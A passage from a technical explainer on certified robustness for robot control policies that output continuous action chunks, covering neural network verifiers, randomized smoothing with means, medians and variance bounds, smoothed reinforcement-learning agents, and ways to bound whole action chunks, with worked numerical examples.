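The remaining error comes from the one ReLU that may be on or off. A verifier can remove this error by treating the two cases separately. If z is at least 0, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If z is below 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. So y is never below 0.2, and this bound is exact. This method is called branch and bound, and its drawback is that n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

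| Method | Proven interval for y |
|---|---|
| Product of infinity norms (2 × 2 = 4) | 0.00 to 0.80 |
| Interval propagation | 0.00 to 0.70 |
| Linear propagation | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Linear propagation with one split | 0.20 to 0.60 (exact) |

The differences are modest in this tiny network, but in a deep one, interval propagation introduces the same error at every layer. The final interval can then easily cover the whole action range unless training has kept the intermediate intervals narrow.

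### What current verifiers handle

The yearly neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows well what these methods can do. Each task has a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The property can be a range for a continuous output, so the formula for certified actions fits the format directly.

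α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU, came first in the VNN-COMP verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. In the regular track of 2026, it proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, out of 3,373 tasks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). However, a proof is reliable only if the software that produced it is, and the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, another strong tool.

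The benchmark closest to a camera-driven policy is LinearizeNN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes it as an image-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The verifier must prove that the controller's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The verifier therefore searches a four-dimensional space instead of all possible images, and the proof covers only images that this generator can produce. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters.

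Other benchmarks with continuous outputs or controllers are also small in at least one respect:

- The Collins benchmark predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values, with networks of up to 262,000 parameters. Its robustness tasks disturb between 2 and 16 of the inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks in 2026.
- LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a simulated drone under a neural controller. It has six inputs and 275 parameters.
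- The cersyve benchmark checks safety conditions for control systems with two to six state variables and a few thousand parameters. Three tools solved all 12 tasks in 2026.

The tasks in which every pixel of an image can change independently are mostly classification. One benchmark contains vision transformers, the type of network behind most VLAs, but their designers deliberately reduced them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and each value may change by 1/255.

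Networks trained to be easy to verify also lose accuracy. The 2026 competition included six convolutional image classifiers of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ones trained against changes of 8/255 per value classified only about 57% of clean test images correctly, and the verifier certified about 35%. For changes of 2/255, the figures were 84–85% and 60–66%. Verification is slow as well. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN still failed to finish on up to 14% of the images for one of the networks. The arm in the running example has 0.16 seconds between queries, so an engineer would run such a verifier offline. The proofs would then cover boxes around recorded observations, but the robot will see other images.

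### Policies that refine a chunk in several steps

Diffusion and flow-matching policies call their network several times for each action chunk. They start from random noise a₀ and repeatedly add a correction,

$$a_{k+1}=a_k+h\,v(a_k,t_k,x),$$

where v, the velocity field, is the network's output, h is the step size, t_k is the time at step k, and x is the observation. This update is called an Euler step. A disturbed observation enters at every step, and the deviation it has already caused enters again through a_k.

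Suppose v changes by at most L_a per unit of change in the action and by at most L_x per unit of change in the observation. If the disturbed and undisturbed runs start from the same noise, their distance e_k after k steps satisfies

$$e_{k+1}\le(1+hL_a)\,e_k+h\,L_x\|\delta\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_N\le\frac{(1+hL_a)^N-1}{L_a}\,L_x\|\delta\| .$$

With 10 steps of size 0.1 and L_a = 3, the factor in front of L_x is (1.3¹⁰ − 1)/3, or about 4.3. If a single call has L_x = 5, the bound for the whole chunk is then about 21. Raising L_a to 10 raises the factor to about 102. These constants are invented to show how the bound grows.

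The real growth may be much smaller, because a Lipschitz constant can be the same whether the field pushes actions apart or pulls them together. Flow matching trains the network to move noise in a straight line towards the demonstrated action. If each observation x has exactly one right action a*(x), the ideal field is (a*(x) − a)/(1 − t). Ten Euler steps of size 0.1 then end exactly at a*(x), whatever the starting noise, so the sampler is as sensitive to x as a*(x) is. Even with the correct constants at each step, the recursion above gives a bound ten times as large as this sensitivity.

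When there are two good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, the field must send some noise values left and others right. Near the boundary between them, a tiny change in the observation can switch the route and change the chunk a lot. A better proof technique can't give a valid small bound there, because the chunk really is that sensitive. OpenVLA-OFT outputs its chunk in one pass, which avoids the repeated steps, but the sensitivity of that one pass still has to be bounded.

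### Policies with billions of weights

Neither of the two Lipschitz studies tested a VLA. Wu and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 512 units for their simulated robots, and Barbara and colleagues left open whether the benefits carry over to real robots. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. OpenVLA has about seven billion, some 50 times as many.

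A transformer's attention layers are an obstacle in addition to its size. They multiply quantities computed from the input with each other, so their response to a small change can grow with the size of the input. Standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz bound over unlimited inputs. To get one, a designer must limit what enters each attention layer or use a different kind of attention. A VLA also has dozens of these layers, and an error in the bound at one layer carries into all the layers after it.

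Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that the complexity that makes learned policies capable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. This describes proofs from weights quite well. An engineer could get a useful action bound today for a small controller that reads joint angles, but the published results above don't provide one for a VLA that reads camera images. An engineer who wants to use these methods with a VLA might do better to apply them to a small network between the VLA and the motors. That would bound how the small network responds to errors in its inputs, but not how the VLA responds to a disturbed image.

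## How does randomized smoothing bound one continuous output?

To smooth one coordinate of an action, the robot combines the base model's outputs on the noisy copies of the image into one number, usually their mean or median. How far an attacker can move that number depends on the statistic and on what the engineer knows about the noisy outputs.

For example, the arm's hand height ranges from −1 to +1, which represents ten centimetres. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 per pixel value, and the attacker can change the image by an l2 distance of ε = 0.125, so ε/σ = 0.5. On noisy copies of the undisturbed image, the heights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05.

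### The mean

Let the base model f have outputs between l and u, and let g(x) be the mean of f(x + G), where G is again the noise. Rescale the outputs so that l becomes 0 and u becomes 1. Each rescaled output can then serve as the probability that a biased coin lands heads. The rescaled mean is the overall probability of heads, and the Gaussian bound limits how far any such probability can move. In the original units,

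$$g(x+\delta)\;\le\; l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\Big)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the lower limit has a minus sign in front of ε/σ. The mean height of 0 is halfway between the limits, so Φ⁻¹ is zero and the upper limit is −1 + 2Φ(0.5), or 0.383. The attacker might move the hand by 19 millimetres.

A bound of 0.383 is large for a policy whose outputs hardly scatter, but the formula ignores this scatter because it has to hold for every base model with the same mean and limits. One such model outputs −1 on half of the noisy images and +1 on the other half. If the boundary between the halves is perpendicular to the attacker's shift, this model's mean does move by 0.383.

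Chiang and colleagues also point out that the bound depends on where the mean lies. A mean of 0.9 can fall only to 0.75 or rise only to 0.97, so the same policy looks steadier near the ends of its range than in the middle. If the output has no known limits, there is no bound.

### The median and other percentiles

Chiang and colleagues therefore replaced the mean with a percentile. Let h_p(x) be the value that a share p of the noisy outputs at x do not exceed, so that p = 0.5 gives the median. For every disturbance of length at most ε,

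$$h_{\underline p}(x)\le h_p(x+\delta)\le h_{\overline p}(x),\qquad \underline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),\quad \overline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The proof applies the Gaussian bound to the yes-or-no question of whether a noisy output is at most the upper limit U. At x, the answer is yes with probability at least p̄. At x + δ, it is yes with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) − ε/σ), which equals p, so the p-th percentile of the noisy outputs there is at most U. The lower limit follows in the same way.

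With ε/σ = 0.5, the disturbed median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the undisturbed outputs. For the hand height, these are −0.025 and +0.025, or 1.25 millimetres either way. The bound uses the whole distribution of the outputs, so it is tight for a steady policy. No tighter bound is possible for this distribution, because the median moves by the full 0.025 if the height rises linearly in the direction of the attacker's shift.

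#### Estimating the percentiles

Nobody knows the exact percentiles of a neural network's outputs, so the procedure sorts n sampled outputs and picks one that is very likely to lie beyond the true percentile. The q-th smallest sample is at least as large as the p̄ percentile if at most q − 1 samples fall below that percentile, which has a probability of at least

$$\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\overline p^{\,i}(1-\overline p)^{\,n-i}.$$

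The procedure takes the smallest q for which this sum reaches the desired confidence. (Chiang and colleagues print the sum as running from 1 to q, which would usually pick an index one too low.) At 99.9% confidence with 100 noisy copies, q is 84 instead of 69, and the upper limit for the hand height is about 0.048. With 2,000 copies, the limit is about 0.030.

A second sampling error arises because the proof bounds the exact median, but the robot executes the median of a finite sample. With 100 copies, the sampled height typically differs from the exact median by 0.006. With five copies, the typical difference is 0.027, which is more than the attacker can shift the exact median.

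#### Two good actions

When a policy has two good actions, the choice between mean and median changes what the robot does. Suppose the arm can pass an obstacle on the left, at −0.5, or on the right, at +0.5, and 60% of the noisy outputs go left. The arm passes on the left if it follows the median, −0.5, but hits the obstacle if it follows the mean, −0.1.

The mean has the tighter certificate, though. With ε/σ = 0.5 and output limits of ±0.5, the mean can rise to at most 0.10, a shift of 0.2, while the median can jump by 1 to the other route. This seems like a good reason not to choose a statistic by the size of its bound alone. But the median's advantage holds only when the engineer smooths a single number, because the medians of several coordinates may belong to different routes.

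### Accepted regions

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user define which outputs are acceptable, for example heights within 0.1 of zero, and how probable an acceptable output has to be. If a share p_A of the noisy outputs at x lies in the accepted region, the Gaussian bound keeps this share at P or above for every disturbance up to length

$$r=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

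In the example, 95.4% of the heights are acceptable, so the certified radius is 0.21 for P = 0.8 and 0.42 for P = 0.5. With P = 0.5, the formula is the same as for a classifier with two labels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

This certificate applies when a robot runs the policy once per query, on a single noisy copy. P is then the chance that an executed action is acceptable, not the statistical confidence in the estimate of p_A. With P = 0.8, one action in five may take any value. Over twenty queries, the guaranteed chance that every action is acceptable is about 1%.

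If we average over many copies, one extreme output can move the average out of the region. *RS-Reg* therefore assumes limits on the outputs, and if those limits are loose, the average can have a smaller certified radius than the single noisy run.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (late 2024), Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues solve this with α-smoothing, which sorts the n outputs, discards a fraction α of them at each end and averages the rest. The result is the ordinary mean when α = 0 and essentially the median when α is close to one half.

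Suppose that each noisy output is acceptable with probability q and that trimming removes k outputs from each end. If no more than k outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes every one of them that lies above or below the region. All the remaining outputs are acceptable, and so is their average, provided the region is an interval. The trimmed mean is therefore acceptable with probability at least

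$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-q)^i\,q^{\,n-i}.$$

With 50 copies and q = 0.9, trimming 20% at each end raises the guaranteed probability from 0.90 to 0.99. Without trimming, the guarantee falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, because all 50 outputs must be acceptable. To get the certified radius for a desired P, one finds the q that gives this probability and substitutes it for P in the radius formula.

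For the hand height, a 99% guarantee at ε/σ = 0.5 needs an accepted region of ±0.152 with a single noisy run and ±0.104 with these 50 copies. With very many copies and α close to one half, the region can shrink to ±0.051, which is still twice what the percentile certificate gives for nearly the same statistic.

The factor of two comes from considering only whether an output is inside the region. In the worst case, the shift moves some outputs above the region and others below it at once. The median would then hardly move, because the two groups balance. The percentile proof treats each side separately, so it doesn't have to account for this case.

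The α-smoothing guarantee, however, holds for the finite average that the robot computes. The certificates for exact means and medians must also allow for sampling error in the executed action.

### Variance and gradient

In July's machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, returned to the mean and asked how much its bound improves if one also measures the variance of the noisy outputs. Let this variance be at most V. For a disturbance of length r,

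$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{V}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1}.$$

To see why, let w be the factor by which the shift multiplies the density of each noisy image. The change in the mean is the average of (f − g(x))(w − 1) over the undisturbed noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of f times the standard deviation of w, which are the two square roots above. The two sides are equal when f − g(x) is proportional to w − 1, so the worst base model is an exponential ramp in the direction of the shift.

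Zhang and Frank derive this function with the calculus of variations. It corresponds to the worst set in the label proof, but with outputs that can vary continuously. For a tolerance τ, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{V}\right)}.$$

In the hand-height example, the standard deviation of 0.05 limits the shift to 0.05 × √(e^0.25 − 1), or 0.027. The earlier limit of 0.383 came from a base model that jumps between −1 and +1, which this standard deviation rules out.

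#### Adding the slope

The variance doesn't distinguish between outputs that rise steadily in one direction and outputs that merely fluctuate. Zhang and Frank therefore also use the length of the gradient of g, written here as s. The linear part of f, which produces this slope, changes the mean by at most rs and accounts for σ²s² of the variance. The rest of f has a variance of at most V − σ²s² and can only respond to the part of w that is not linear either. Adding the two effects gives

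$$\Delta(r)=rs+\sqrt{V-\sigma^2s^2}\;\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

The worst disturbance points along the gradient, but the formula needs only the gradient's length. This avoids estimating every component, which would take far too many samples for a whole image.

With s = 0, the bound for the hand height falls to 0.009, or less than half a millimetre. To first order, a disturbance doesn't change the mean, so for small disturbances the bound grows with the square of r. But a slope of zero is the favourable case. If f is linear, s is 0.2 and the bound is 0.025. The worst slope is about 0.19, where the formula gives 0.027, the same bound as the variance alone gives. Using the slope therefore helps to the extent that the engineer can show it is small.

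#### Finding the radius

The algorithm searches for the radius because no simple formula gives it when the slope is involved. Its inputs are the noise level, a tolerance, an allowed error probability and an upper limit for the search. It divides the error probability equally between the estimates of the variance and the slope. It then uses the upper end of the confidence interval for V and whichever slope in its interval gives the worst result. Since Δ(r) always increases with r, the algorithm can search by repeatedly halving the interval of possible radii.

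For a tolerance of 0.05, a slope of zero and a search from 0 to 1, the algorithm first tries r = 0.5, where Δ is 0.352 and exceeds the tolerance. At r = 0.25, Δ is 0.042, which is within the tolerance. At r = 0.375, Δ is 0.125, which is again too large, and the search converges to r = 0.268. The variance alone would give r = 0.208, and the median would give r = 0.250.

Known limits on the output can tighten the bound further. The worst base model is then the same kind of ramp, clipped at those limits. Zhang and Frank proved that this model varies only along the gradient, which reduces the search from functions on whole images to functions of one variable. The remaining problem has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it.

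### The example side by side

| Statistic | Information in the proof | Largest shift of the height |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | output limits | 0.383 |
| Mean, trimmed almost to the median | share of outputs in a region | 0.051 |
| Mean | variance | 0.027 |
| Median | percentiles | 0.025 |
| Mean | variance and a slope of zero | 0.009 |

These figures assume that the engineer knows the distribution exactly. They also assume normally distributed outputs, which favor the variance bound. Suppose that 1% of the noisy copies make the policy output +1 because it mistakes something in the noise for a different object. The standard deviation rises to 0.11 and the variance bound to 0.059, while the median bound stays near 0.025. A sample of 100 noisy copies has a 37% chance of containing no such output, in which case the engineer would underestimate the variance and compute a bound that is too tight.

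Zhang and Frank acknowledge part of this problem. Their confidence intervals use a large-sample approximation, so the intervals don't strictly guarantee the stated confidence at any finite sample size. Zhang and Frank consider the approximation highly accurate from about 10,000 samples, although their experiments on synthetic functions and on faces used 5,000. The percentile estimate does guarantee its stated confidence, because its binomial formula is exact for continuous outputs at any sample size.

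The slope is also hard to measure on camera images. For an image with d values and a true slope of zero, the natural estimate of σ²s² has a standard error of roughly V√(2d)/n. With the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image and 10,000 samples, this is 0.4% of V. With the 150,528 values of a camera image and 100 samples, it is more than five times V. Since σ²s² can't exceed V, the estimate is then uninformative, and the bound reduces to the one that uses the variance alone. The median therefore looks like the better choice for a robot that has time for only 100 samples.

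### The experiment on rotated digits

Zhang and Frank tested their certificate on a network that takes an image of a rotated handwritten digit and outputs the digit's angle. They used 100 test images, a tolerance of 10 degrees and five noise levels from 0.06 to 0.75, and reported each method's results at its best noise level.

| Certificate | Best σ | Mean certified radius | Correct and certified at radius 0.15 |
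|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, mean and variance | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |
| Limits, mean, variance and slope | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |

In the last column, each method uses the noise level that gave it the best accuracy, which was the same across methods for these figures. The certificate with the slope had a larger radius than α-smoothing on 94 of the 100 images, including the six for which α-smoothing certified nothing. Still, an l2 radius of 0.21 is small. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, it allows a change of 0.0075 per pixel, or about two intensity levels in an 8-bit image.

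Much of the difference comes from the noise levels. At σ = 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified nothing because too few outputs stayed within 10 degrees. The certificate for the mean could still work with the larger noise, because the mean can be steady even when individual outputs scatter widely.

But the comparison leaves out the percentile certificate, which doesn't require most outputs to be in the region. If the outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of twice the tolerance, only 38% of them are acceptable and α-smoothing certifies nothing, while the median still has a certified radius of 0.5σ. Zhang and Frank say that Chiang and colleagues' method cuts the output into discrete values, but its bound for box coordinates is continuous, and it would have been a stronger baseline.

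They also attacked the smoothed digit model directly on 100 images, at σ = 0.5. On 18 images, the attack found no disturbance of length below 5 that broke the tolerance. On the other 82, the shortest successful disturbance was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius, so the certificate is rather conservative. But on two images the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at only 39% of it. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error. The certificate holds only with 95% confidence, so it doesn't rule out such failures, and two in 100 is below the 5% that this confidence level allows.

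A second test was to estimate a person's age from a photograph to within six years. The mean radius was 2.15 with the slope, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the 100 images. All three did best with noise of σ = 0.75, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise this strong hides most of a face, so the radii alone are a poor measure of how useful the smoothed model is.

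### Which prediction is at the centre?

Zhang and Frank also object to how earlier certificates define robustness. They say that *RS-Reg* and α-smoothing keep the smoothed output close to the base model's output f(x), although the robot runs the smoothed model. An operator would rather know how far the smoothed model's prediction g(x) can move. They add that centring the region on g(x) instead would invalidate the guarantee.

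The papers of Rekavandi and colleagues mostly support the description. Their formal definition centres the region on a value y that belongs to the example, and they introduce y in both papers as the output of the base model. They define the attacker's aim in *RS-Reg* as a large deviation from f(x), and they write in the α-smoothing paper that the user sets the region around f(x).

The claim about invalid guarantees seems too strong, though. Both proofs work for any fixed region, whether or not f(x) is at its centre. A problem arises only if the engineer computes the centre from the same noisy outputs used to estimate p_A, because the region then depends on those outputs. The engineer can avoid this by computing the centre from one batch and estimating p_A from a second, just as the label certificate uses separate samples to guess the top label.

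Even a region around f(x) bounds how far a disturbance can move the smoothed model's output. If the clean and disturbed outputs both lie within τ of f(x), they lie within 2τ of each other. The objection also doesn't apply to the method of Chiang and colleagues, whose limits are percentiles on either side of the smoothed median.

Centring on the smoothed prediction lets a robot compute the certificate at the image it receives, without seeing the undisturbed image. If the undisturbed image lies within the certified radius of the received image, the smoothed action for the undisturbed image lies within the tolerance of the action the robot is about to execute.

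### Smoothed agents with continuous actions

In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) applied the median to simulated walking robots. Their method, S-PPO, is a version of PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a policy by trial and reward. The policy reads joint angles and speeds and outputs joint torques. S-PPO takes the median of each torque over noisy copies of these readings, both during and after training, and certifies that median with the percentile bound.

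With σ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and 100 copies, allowing for sampling error moves the percentiles from the 31st and 69th to about the 21st and 79th. In the hand-height example, this would raise the bound from 0.025 to 0.041.

To compare policies, Sun and colleagues measure the l2 distance between the upper and lower limits of the action and divide it by 2ε. For the simulated robot Walker, a policy trained with ordinary PPO and smoothed only at run time scored 5.0, and S-PPO scored 2.9. For Hopper, the scores were 4.2 and 1.6. S-PPO had the tighter bound in 11 of 12 such comparisons, which included combinations with other robust training methods.

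A score of 2.9 means that, for ε = 0.1, half the distance between the limits is 0.29. This restricts torques, which range from −1 to +1, but not tightly.

The measured rewards show what training under noise adds. The worst reward in this table is the lowest average under four kinds of attack.

| Task | Ordinary PPO, clean / worst | Smoothed at run time only, clean / worst | S-PPO, clean / worst |
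|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4301 / 275 | 3582 / 401 | 4552 / 944 |
| Hopper | 3321 / 695 | 3211 / 707 | 3583 / 995 |
| Humanoid | 4913 / 153 | 4875 / 153 | 6956 / 265 |
| Ant | 6141 / −1817 | 6106 / −1817 | 5654 / 474 |
| HalfCheetah | 5371 / −489 | 5272 / −490 | 5140 / 2648 |

Smoothing an existing policy at run time gave almost no protection against the strongest attack. S-PPO did better on all five tasks, but on four it still lost more than 70% of its reward. The best result on Walker came from combining S-PPO with SGLD, a training method that penalises differences between the policy's outputs on disturbed and undisturbed readings. The resulting policy scored 4,566 without an attack and 4,026 in the worst case.

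The certificate gives only a loose bound against attacks of this size. They could shift each of Walker's 17 readings by 0.075, for a total l2 length of up to 0.31, or about 1.5σ. The limits are then the 6th and 94th percentiles, even before allowing for sampling error.

Sun and colleagues also report that five noisy copies are enough for a high clean reward and take 2.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 9.4 for 100 copies. A single copy did just as well on Walker, with a reward of 4,654 compared with 4,552 for 100. An engineer therefore can't use the clean reward to choose the number of copies. That choice depends on the certificate and on how much sampling error is acceptable for the task.

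### What the noise costs

For policies that read a few joint sensors, training under noise seems to prevent most of the loss in reward. The policies lost 8% of their clean reward on Ant and 4% on HalfCheetah, and gained reward on the other three tasks. Noise is harder to handle for policies that read images. Sun and colleagues also smoothed agents that play Pong from the screen, at σ = 0.1. These agents choose among a few moves, so their certificates are for discrete labels, but the noise affects the network in the same way. The ordinary agent won every point without noise, for a score of 21. Under noise its score fell to −20.8, because it won almost no points.

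They recovered a score of 20.4 by training a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from the image before it reaches the agent. The proof still holds in full because the denoiser and the agent together count as a single function.

Chiang and colleagues found that smoothing the object detector YOLOv3 with σ = 0.25 cut its average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 48.7% to 9.5%. Adding an off-the-shelf denoiser raised it to 32.0%. The guaranteed precision against disturbances of length 0.36 was only about 4%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects it found by 1.1 percentage points, so the guarantee is probably very loose here.

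More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If the height responds roughly linearly to changes in the image, doubling the noise also doubles the scatter of the outputs, so the median's certified radius for a given tolerance stays the same. Stronger noise helps mainly when the base model's output varies erratically under small changes to the image and the noise averages out this variation. An engineer should therefore start with weak noise and increase it only if the radius grows enough to justify the loss of accuracy.

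Some developers conclude that the smoothed model isn't worth running. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. The best policy succeeded in 95.0% of cases on clean observations and 77.5% under the worst attack setting, compared with 95.8% and 2.5% for ordinary training. Part of its training encouraged a large certified radius. But smoothing any of the policies with σ = 0.10 cut clean success to about 65%, so Ahmed deployed the unsmoothed model.

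Ahmed says that the certificate doesn't cover that model. It also certifies a label, since each robot only chooses between waiting and moving in one of four directions. The same gap between the base and smoothed models would exist for continuous actions. A base model can output an extreme action at one disturbed image and steady actions at all the images around it. That one image barely changes the smoothed model's output, but a robot running the base model would execute the extreme action.

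Ahmed treats the certified radius as a check on how smooth the trained policy is, but it can be misleading even for this purpose. The policy with the largest mean radius, 0.207, succeeded in only 57.5% of cases without an attack and in 0.8% under the worst attack. The best policy had a smaller mean radius of 0.141.

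## How can a whole action chunk be bounded at once?

The percentile bound covers one number, but a policy outputs a whole chunk of numbers. The chunks in this section have H = 16 steps, twice as many as before, and D = 7 coordinates per step, for a total of 112 numbers. Chiang and colleagues bounded the corners of a detected box one coordinate at a time, and an engineer can bound a chunk the same way.

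### A separate bound for every coordinate

The robot takes the median of each of the 112 coordinates and executes the resulting chunk. Each median has a lower and an upper limit, so there are 224 one-sided bounds. If the percentiles are exact, all 224 hold at once for every disturbance up to length ε. A bound can fail only if its percentile is estimated wrongly, but any of the 224 estimates could be wrong, so each bound needs a higher confidence level, as with the token certificates. Allowing each one a failure probability of 0.001/224, or about 0.0000045, keeps the probability that any of them fails at or below 0.001, however strongly the coordinates are correlated.

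Requiring all 224 bounds to hold together loosens each one very little. With 1,000 noisy copies and ε/σ = 0.5, an upper limit computed alone uses the sample at about the 74th percentile, while one that must hold together with the other bounds uses the sample at about the 76th. For the hand height from the previous section, whose noisy values have a standard deviation of 0.05, this raises the limit from about 0.032 to 0.035. With only 100 copies, the limit moves from the 84th smallest sample to the 89th, which raises it from about 0.048 to 0.059.

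Token certificates performed much worse than median bounds when combined, because a token near a bin edge has no certificate. A median always has some bound, so adding coordinates widens the limits only slightly.

### What the box leaves out

The 224 limits form a box in the space of chunks, and the disturbed chunk lies inside it. The box is usually much larger than the set of chunks that a disturbance can produce.

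Suppose the height coordinate of each action is the vertical distance to move in that step, on the same scale as before. Without sampling error, each of the 16 heights can change by up to 0.025, or 1.25 millimetres. Two policies can have this same box of bounds but respond differently to an attack. In policy A, all 16 heights depend on the same feature of the image, so they rise and fall together. In policy B, each height responds equally strongly to a different, unrelated feature, so an attacker who wants to change all 16 has to divide the disturbance among the features.

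| | Box | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the net movement over 16 steps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Largest zigzag (up in one step, down in the next) | ±0.025 | none | ±0.006 |

For policy A, only two of the box's 65,536 corners are reachable, the ones where all the heights shift in the same direction. Most of the others are jagged movements that no disturbance can cause. But at one of the two reachable corners, a constant shift of 0.025 per step adds up to 0.4 over the chunk, so the hand ends up 20 millimetres from where it should be, although no single action changes by more than 1.25 millimetres.

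For policy B, the box overstates the possible drift by a factor of four. An engineer who wants to limit the drift to 10 millimetres would reject both policies based on the box, even though policy B can drift by at most 5 millimetres.

The box is fine for questions about one coordinate at one step, such as whether any single movement exceeds a speed limit.

### Numbers computed from the chunk

The percentile proof works for any function that turns an image into one number. An engineer can therefore add a formula after the network that reduces the whole chunk to one number, such as its net movement or its largest change between consecutive steps, which is essentially an acceleration. The engineer computes this number for every noisy chunk, takes the median, and bounds the median with the same two percentiles.

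These bounds do take the correlations into account. The net movement has a standard deviation of 0.8 under policy A and 0.2 under policy B, so at ε/σ = 0.5 its median can change by at most 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B, and both limits are exact. Under policy A, the largest change between steps is the same in every noisy copy, so its median can't change. Each extra quantity adds only two bounds to the 224.

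These bounds apply to the median of the sums, but the robot executes the chunk of medians. The net movement of that chunk is the sum of the medians, which can differ from the median of the sums.

For example, suppose every noisy copy lifts the hand by 1 in a single step, but the noise makes the lift equally likely to fall on any of the 16 steps. Every copy has a net movement of 1, so the median net movement is 1, and its certificate allows no change. But at each step, on average 15 out of 16 copies output 0, so the median at every step is 0 and the executed chunk never lifts the hand.

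The two quantities agree when the noisy chunks are spread symmetrically around a central chunk, as with a normal distribution. An engineer could also make them agree by spreading the difference evenly over the steps. In the example, this would raise the hand by 1/16 in every step. The net movement would then have a valid certificate, but the hand might rise before the gripper has closed.

#### The mean chunk

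The mean doesn't have this problem, because the sum of the means is always the mean of the sums. Zhang and Frank state their variance bound for a one-dimensional output, and any weighted sum of the chunk's numbers is one. Let g(x) be the mean chunk, Σ the covariance matrix of the noisy chunks, and c a list of 112 weights. Their bound then gives

$$\big|c\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{c^{\top}\Sigma\,c}\;\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2}-1}$$

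for every disturbance δ of length at most ε and every choice of c. Together these inequalities confine the mean chunk to an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where the noisy chunks scatter and thin elsewhere. With ε/σ = 0.5, the net movement of the executed chunk can change by at most 0.43 for policy A and 0.11 for policy B, and for policy A the ellipsoid contains no zigzag.

Estimating the ellipsoid is harder than estimating percentiles because the covariance matrix for 112 coordinates has 6,328 distinct entries. With 100 noisy copies, the estimated matrix always has zero variance in some directions, and the formula would wrongly certify that the chunk can't move in those directions. It is safer to choose a few weighted sums of the coordinates in advance and estimate the variance of each.

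### When two good plans become one bad one

The mean chunk can also hit an obstacle when some noisy copies pass it on the left and others on the right, as in the previous section. The median of a single number avoids this, but the medians of several numbers can fail the same way.

Suppose 40% of the noisy copies pass the obstacle on the right, 30% pass it on the left early in the chunk, and 30% pass it on the left late in the chunk. The table gives the hand's sideways position at an early and a late step.

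| | Share of copies | Early step | Late step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, passing early | 30% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Left, passing late | 30% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right | 40% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | +0.05 | +0.05 |

All three plans avoid the obstacle, but the chunk of medians goes straight at it. The chunk's certificate might still be valid, since it only limits how far a disturbance can move this bad chunk.

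Chiang and colleagues' method takes the median of each box coordinate separately, so the four coordinates of the returned box can come from different predictions. They write that the median has the advantage of always returning something the base model could output, and that if the detector predicts two distinct boxes, the median picks one instead of averaging them. This is true for a single coordinate, but not necessarily for a whole box.

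### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, treat the whole output as one object. They introduced the method for outputs such as images and bounding boxes, and it needs only a distance d between two outputs. In this case, the outputs are action chunks. A ball of radius r around a chunk z contains every chunk whose distance from z is at most r. The smoothed policy returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs:

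$$\bar\pi(x)=\text{the } z \text{ with the smallest } r \text{ for which } P\big(d(\pi(x+G),z)\le r\big)\ge \tfrac12 .$$

Outliers have little effect, because moving a chunk that is already outside the ball farther away changes nothing. The method also doesn't require known limits on the outputs.

#### Why the bound is twice a radius

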